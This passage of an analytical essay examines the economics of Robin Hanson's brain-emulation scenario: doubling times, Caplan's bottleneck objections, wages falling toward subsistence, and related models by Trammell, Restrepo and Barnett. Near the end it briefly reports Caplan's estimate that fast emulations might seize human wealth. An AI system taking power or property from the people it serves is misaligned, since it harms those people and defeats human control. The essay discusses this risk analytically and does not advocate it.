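(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / 0.23 = 45% a year

In Hanson's scenario, output doubles every 18 months once emulations become cheaper than human workers. This is because labor is no longer limited by the slow growth of the human population, and can grow as fast as investors can buy ever cheaper computers.

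If some jobs stay exclusively human and keep α at 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months. If computer prices halve every four years instead of two, the doubling time is 34 months. If computer prices stop falling, growth after the transition is 1% divided by 0.23, or 4.3%, the same as before. The 18-month figure therefore depends almost entirely on computer prices continuing to fall, which recent rental prices put in doubt.

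Hanson calls his parameters conservative, and raising the three shares by 20% cuts the doubling time to less than six months. In another version of his model, where technology improves with production experience, lowering human labor's share from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth becomes impossible. The model is good evidence that growth could speed up, but it is too sensitive to these parameters to reliably show how much.

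### The case for doubling every month

The book's estimate is much faster, at a month or less, and rests on different evidence. Hanson expects faster growth mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make other machines. The time factories take to copy themselves would then limit growth. He cites a 3D printer that can print about half of its own components in three days. If the other half took as long, the printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. He infers from this that present manufacturing could copy itself in a few weeks to a few months.

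A printer is a small part of an economy, though. Somebody still has to supply its materials and power and assemble its parts, and an em economy would also have to copy chip factories, which now take years to build. Ems might build them faster, but the printer is not evidence that they could do it in a month.

Hanson also argues from history. By his estimates, the hunting population doubled about every quarter of a million years, the farming economy every 900 years, and the industrial economy every 15 years. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. In 2008 he concluded that another such jump would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. His estimates imply a slower range, from three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). A more recent post of his, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, is closer to this range. He expects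 a transition lasting about a decade, after which the economy may double "every few months or faster".

Two jumps are very little data, and Hanson admits in the book that they offer only a weak clue. The growth paper made an earlier projection from the same kind of data, and its median prediction was that the world economy would move to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025. Nothing like that had happened by late 2026, although a median prediction can easily miss by decades.

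### Caplan's objection

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" in a 2016 review on Econlib. He argued that hundreds of bottlenecks would prevent it, and that zoning alone might be enough to do so. Even the countries friendliest to ems would have other regulations, scarce natural resources and a limited number of good locations. If ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual pace. Caplan said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the economy's growth rate.

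Hanson answered in his Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em* that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles probably did delay both, he wrote, but people eventually overcame them. He expects regulation to delay the em era too, and his book is about what happens afterwards. Cities and nations would have a strong reason to remove the obstacles, because the first to do so might quickly dominate the world.

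Caplan replied on Econlib that doubling every month means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", and that Hanson was applying growth theory to a situation it was never designed for. He thought a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling was generous even if ems arrive, and predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him. He had ruled out even annual doubling in an earlier Econlib post. In a comment on that post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked which bottleneck could not be doubled in a year with any amount of technological progress.

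The disagreement is partly about how easily an economy can substitute other inputs for a scarce one. In Hanson's equation, more of one input can always make up for less of another, so a bottleneck slows growth without stopping it. If ems instead need chips, electricity and land in fixed proportions, the economy can grow only as fast as the supply of the scarcest one. Hanson told a reader of Caplan's review that most of an em economy's output would be the computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication that ems need to subsist. So to double its output every month, the economy would also have to double its supply of chips and power every month.

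Caplan's one-in-a-million probability is still hard to justify. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson replied that standard models allow much faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers, and that growth has twice jumped more than fiftyfold. A large increase in growth seems plausible, but a doubling time of one month has little support beyond the printer and the two jumps. Even if Caplan is right about growth, machines could still take many jobs. In Hanson's model, they go from 25% to 75% of job types in six years even when output per person grows only 2% a year.

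### Bans, taxes and limits on copying

Governments might try to stop the transition, or limit how many copies anyone can make. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could do this, but says it would require strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. With weaker enforcement, he expects the profits from cheap ems to create a large black market. A ban in one country would also leave its firms competing with foreign firms that use ems, and much desk work can be done remotely from another country.

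The black market would probably be small at first, because at break-even an illegal em saves its employer nothing. Large numbers of ems would also be hard to hide. Running 10,000 of them around the clock at $30 an hour costs about $2.6 billion a year, which means a very large data center. If prices keep halving every two years, ten years later the same workforce costs about $82 million a year, and each em saves its employer $29 of every $30 in wages. A ban is therefore easiest to enforce around break-even and gets harder to enforce every year as prices fall.

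A ban that eventually failed would have the same effect as late cell models. Hanson warned in 1994 that delay would make the transition more sudden, because the supporting technologies would be more mature by then. It would also widen the first ems' lead, since copying them and running them fast would be cheaper. For similar reasons, he and Sandberg favor speeding up the neuroscience, so that ems arrive while hardware is still expensive. This would give people more warning but could bring the transition forward.

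Hanson preferred taxing emulations to forbidding them, with the proceeds going to people who would otherwise lose out. A tax would not delay replacement for long. If the cost of running an emulation halves every two years, a tax equal to that cost would double the price of its work and delay replacement by two years.

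## How far wages would fall, for emulations and for humans

An em can cost less than a human worker without pay falling very far. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson went in a few sentences from cheap ems to humans losing their jobs, and then to wages near subsistence. Those sentences cover three separate thresholds: an em's cost falls below the human wage, the market wage falls close to the cost of running an em, and the market wage falls below human subsistence, the lowest income on which a person can live.

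Wages could stay high enough for people to live on even after ems become cheaper than human workers. If one company owns all the ems, it can charge almost as much as a human earns. If factories can't make enough em hardware, employers will bid up its rent, and wages will stay near the human level. If competition pushes wages down to the cost of running an em, hardware prices might still stop falling when that cost is $10 an hour, which a person can live on.

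### Why copies would compete wages down

Hanson's case for low emulation wages has four premises: copying is cheap, some capable emulations accept low pay, they don't collude, and the law doesn't stop them. Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and the lawyer in his 1994 essay is willing to be copied if each copy earns $20,000 a year, including the money for its loan payments. She and her copies would then keep copying until pay fell close to $20,000. Hanson points out that many of the original lawyers would be out of work, although more contract lawyers would be working than before, a large fraction of them copies of her.

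In a passage from the book that Econlib reprinted, Hanson calls such wages "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Malthus was writing about people, who have children for reasons other than profit. Bill Woolsey, commenting on Econlib, asked why ems would want there to be as many ems as possible. Their number can grow even if they don't want it to, because lenders can make money by paying for a copy's hardware as long as the copy can earn more than it costs.

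Hanson accepts that few people with valuable skills would work for bare survival. If values stayed the same, he says, wages would stop falling once almost no capable em thought another copy worth making. But he expects copying to change which values are common. Ems who accept less would make up more of the population, and lenders would favor them as the likeliest to repay. Wages would then fall to em subsistence, the level at which a lower standard of living would reduce an em's output so much that it couldn't afford even that. Subsistence includes whatever rest and comfort an em needs to work well. Hanson expects competition to eliminate only the spending that doesn't pay for itself.

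If no em trained in a profession is willing, one from another profession can retrain, as long as the wage covers the cost of learning the job. The argument may hold even without willing ems. In the debate on Overcoming Bias, Caplan argued that ems would start out as slaves because few people would see them as having moral value. An owner could then rent out copies at any price above their running cost, whatever the ems wanted. Hanson sees no good reason to expect most ems to be slaves, and adds that low wages would leave slave owners little profit.

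Collusion could keep wages up for a while. In the 1994 essay, Hanson expects some families of copies to decide centrally how many copies to make, so that they can charge enough to recover their training costs. But a family can't charge much more than that if another family can learn the job. A legal minimum wage for ems would also protect human pay, but governments would find it as hard to enforce as a ban on copying.

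### How close wages would get to the cost of hardware

Hanson estimates that almost all wages would be within a factor of four of hardware and utility costs. He assumes that engineers have scanned 1,000 people whose ems compete for jobs, and have found 1,000 useful "mind tweaks", or small adjustments to an em's brain. With more scans and tweaks, an em is more likely to have a rival who is nearly as good.

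In *Boost For Being Best*, a draft passage for the revised edition, Hanson argues that even in the fiercest competition, the best clan (all the copies of one person) can charge extra for the amount by which it outperforms the second best. If ability follows a bell curve and the ems come from ten billion people, the best person at a task is four to five times as productive as the median person, but only about 3% more productive than the runner-up. That 3% lead would let the best clan take an extra 20 minutes of leisure a day, or 30 minutes if it coordinated with the second-best clan against the third. The gaps at the top could be larger than a bell curve predicts. The five richest people in the world have each been about 10% richer than the next, and a lead of that size would allow roughly an extra hour of leisure a day.

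Readers have disagreed about how far wages would stay above subsistence. The Bayesian Investor blog's *Book review* asked whether they would be 50% or 1% above it, and suggested that Hanson was hinting at 50%. In a comment below the review, a commenter who was apparently Hanson guessed 10%. Another reader, who took Hanson's figure to be double the hardware cost, argued that there would be no margin because ems facing deletion would bid everything they earned for computer time, so a copy that asked for more than its cost would lose its place to one that didn't. Hanson replied that clans pay for training and marketing in return for a share of each copy's wages, and that clans without such contracts go bankrupt.

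That reply explains why pay has to exceed the cost of hardware, but the em doesn't keep the part that goes to its clan. It also means the wage estimates of four times hardware cost and 10% above subsistence could both be right, if training and other necessary costs make up most of the difference.

For human workers, the margin mainly affects how soon wages fall. Suppose the hardware and utilities for a year of em work cost $60,000 at first, the same as the human wage, and the cost halves every two years. With no margin, the wage falls to $15,000 after four years and $1,875 after ten. The table assumes a person needs at least $3,000 a year to live.

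| Wage as a multiple of em running cost | Wage after ten years | Years until the wage is below $3,000 | Years if the cost halves every four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,875 | 8.6 | 17 |
| 1.1 | $2,060 | 8.9 | 18 |
| 1.5 | $2,810 | 9.8 | 20 |
| 2 | $3,750 | 10.6 | 21 |
| 4 | $7,500 | 12.6 | 25 |

Even a factor of four gives human workers only four more years if costs keep halving every two years. But if the cost stops falling at $12,000, wages never fall below human subsistence.

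### What could keep human wages up

In the growth paper, Hanson says wages could well fall below human subsistence if machines can subsist on less. But he gives two exceptions.

If human labor's share of output falls from 25% to 5% and demand for human service keeps it there, human pay first drops to a fifth of what it was, then rises with output per person. If output doubles every 27 months, as in Hanson's example, pay recovers in about five and a half years. If the economy keeps growing at the earlier rate of 4.3% a year, recovery takes 57 years.

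The other exception is that people may be better than machines by an ever larger factor on the remaining tasks. In Hanson's model, the human wage equals the rent on a machine multiplied by the human advantage at the border between human and machine jobs. If the rent halves every two years, that advantage has to double every two years to keep wages level. This is possible for AI that struggles with some kinds of work, but much less likely for ems, because a good em can do any desk job that the scanned person could.

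Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion from a model in which tasks differ in complexity and machines can do more complex ones every year. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks are, machines eventually do them all, and wages collapse however much people save. If there is no limit, wages depend on whether automation takes work away from people faster than new capital makes their remaining work more valuable. With the values in their simulations, wages can keep rising as long as the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by less than 18% a year.

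Wages can also collapse before automation is complete. In one simulation, machines can do everything after 20 years, and wages rise slightly but collapse before then. In another, AI takes over many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of hard ones, and wages collapse and start to recover around year nine. If scarce natural resources receive 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years even in a scenario where they would otherwise rise forever.

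Ems belong in the case where there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, because the human brain has finite computing power and an em reproduces what it does. Society could still reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these jobs "nostalgic", give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing.

### Whether full automation has to lower wages

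The economist Philip Trammell argues that full automation wouldn't necessarily lower wages. It raises output and reduces the share that workers receive, and the wage depends on both. Robots that can do any job are like an increase in the human population, which doesn't lower wages if everyone still has as many tools to work with. He says we can be confident that wages will fall only if machines are very close substitutes for people and there are decreasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input less than doubles output. Returns could decrease if everyone had to share a fixed amount of land.

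Hanson's growth model has both features. Its exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling labor, computers and other capital raises output by only 71%. Trammell thinks constant returns are a better approximation for now, since natural resources receive a small share of income.

With constant returns to scale, wages could fall much more slowly than em costs, because the return on capital rises and a robot's rent therefore falls less than its price. In one of Trammell's examples, if a third of income goes to capital before the robots arrive, halving the capital needed to make a robot lowers wages by 21%. Five halvings in ten years would take a $60,000 wage to about $18,900, compared with $1,875 if it fell in proportion to the cost. But the return on capital would have to rise tenfold over those ten years, which is hard to believe if land, energy or anything else is scarce. Hanson's model doesn't have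 this effect because it keeps interest rates constant in steady growth.

Trammell also shows how wages could fall with constant returns. If machines that work alone improve faster than the tools people use, investors will move their money out of those tools, and human workers will become less productive. This could easily happen with ems, since ems in a data center don't need offices built for people.

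Trammell is skeptical of attempts to say where wages would settle. Korinek and Suh calculated a low wage by making machines perfect substitutes for human workers while keeping one parameter of their model fixed. Trammell points out that they could have got almost any answer by fixing a different parameter.

### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage

People could still have jobs and gain from trading with ems, yet earn too little to live on. Those who expect human work to survive often cite comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain by specializing and trading even if one is better at everything. Suppose an em costs $1 an hour and can either draft ten contracts or check four insurance claims in that time, while a person can draft one contract or check two claims. The person should check claims. But an em can check a claim for 25 cents, so the person earns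 at most 50 cents an hour. If the em's cost falls to 10 cents an hour, the person earns at most 5 cents.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives this limit for an economy in which AI can do all work. Human wages converge to at most the value of the computing needed to replace the worker. Restrepo is more optimistic than Hanson about that value, because in his model the value of a unit of computing eventually levels off, while in Hanson's it keeps falling with computer prices. Restrepo expects labor's share of income to approach zero, while Hanson expects the share paid as wages to rise. They differ partly because Hanson counts what ems earn as wages and Restrepo counts what machines earn as income from computing.

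Restrepo also argues that total human wages would be higher than before AI. A small group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If that were more than they earned outside, moving them would raise total output, and in an efficient economy they would already have moved. So workers as a group must earn at least as much outside the zone as they did before AI.

This works only if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Workers in the zone would also need land, and they would have to outbid AI firms for it. Restrepo acknowledges this but replies that total income from wages and land would still rise, which doesn't help a worker without land. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, also object that Restrepo compares full automation with none at all. They doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to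 full automation.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, estimates the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can replace people in every kind of work. In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence, because people would starve until the survivors were scarce enough to earn more. AI workers remove this floor if they can run on less than a human needs. Barnett thinks innovation could keep wages high for many years but must eventually reach physical limits, while land and energy remain scarce.

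Hanson's short-run and long-run arguments imply that wages fall at very different speeds. Suppose labor receives 60% of output, capital 30% and land 10%, and these shares stay constant. If AI doubles the supply of labor while capital and land stay fixed, wages fall by 24%, and 11 doublings take them from $60,000 to below $3,000. If capital grows as fast as labor, each doubling lowers wages by only 7%, and the same fall takes 43 doublings. So a fall that large within 20 years probably requires AI workers to multiply much faster than capital, unless land's share of income rises sharply.

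One reply to Barnett is that AI is a form of capital, and capital has raised wages since the Industrial Revolution. On this view, people would move up to managing AI workers and starting businesses with them. That is plausible while AI still needs human direction, but a good emulation of a manager can also do the manager's job.

### What humans would live on

Barnett stresses that he is predicting wages, not welfare, because people can also live on investments, government payments and charity. Hanson made the same distinction in 1994, arguing that ems would increase total wealth and that much of their pay would go to whoever lent them the money for their hardware. A person who owned shares in the lenders could stop working and keep getting richer.

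Suppose a household earns $60,000 from work and $6,000 from investments. Its wage falls with the cost of ems, halving every two years, and its investment income grows as fast as world output. If output doubles every 18 months, as in Hanson's growth model, the household's total income falls from $66,000 to about $44,000 after two and a half years, then returns to $66,000 before the end of the fifth year. If output doubles only every 16 years, its total income after ten years is about $11,000. A household with the same starting wage but no investments would have $1,875 after ten years at either growth rate.

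Most people's most valuable asset is their ability to work, which ems would make nearly worthless. Hanson suggested letting people trade part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. They would have to do it well before break-even, because nobody would pay much for wages that were about to collapse. He also worried that people might not diversify even if they could, and would then demand that politicians fix their mistake. He preferred taxing ems to banning them, and the tax could compensate these people, though he noted that if each copy counts as a person, it would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

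Caplan complained on Econlib that Hanson's book says almost nothing about biological humans. By Hanson's account, they would quickly become "fabulously wealthy" owners of the em economy, and Caplan wanted to know how happy they would be and how many children they would have. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson attributed the complaint to Caplan's doubt that robots can be conscious. He answered on Overcoming Bias that "very little happens to biological humans" during the em era, which he expects to last only a year or two, so a book that gave them equal space would have been very short.

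Hanson and Caplan mostly treat humans as a group that owns a great deal. Caplan compares humans to the majority shareholders of General Motors, who don't feel marginalized just because other people assemble the cars. But people who own no shares and have lost their jobs are not in that position, and a year or two is a long time for them to go without an income.

Even humans who own assets might not keep them. Hanson hopes that ems would respect human property because they would depend on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan replied that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, the chance over one human year would be around 40%, because fast ems would go through many generations in that time. He doesn't expect this himself, since he thinks people would select docile ems. Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and could guarantee little,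 especially about what comes after the em era.
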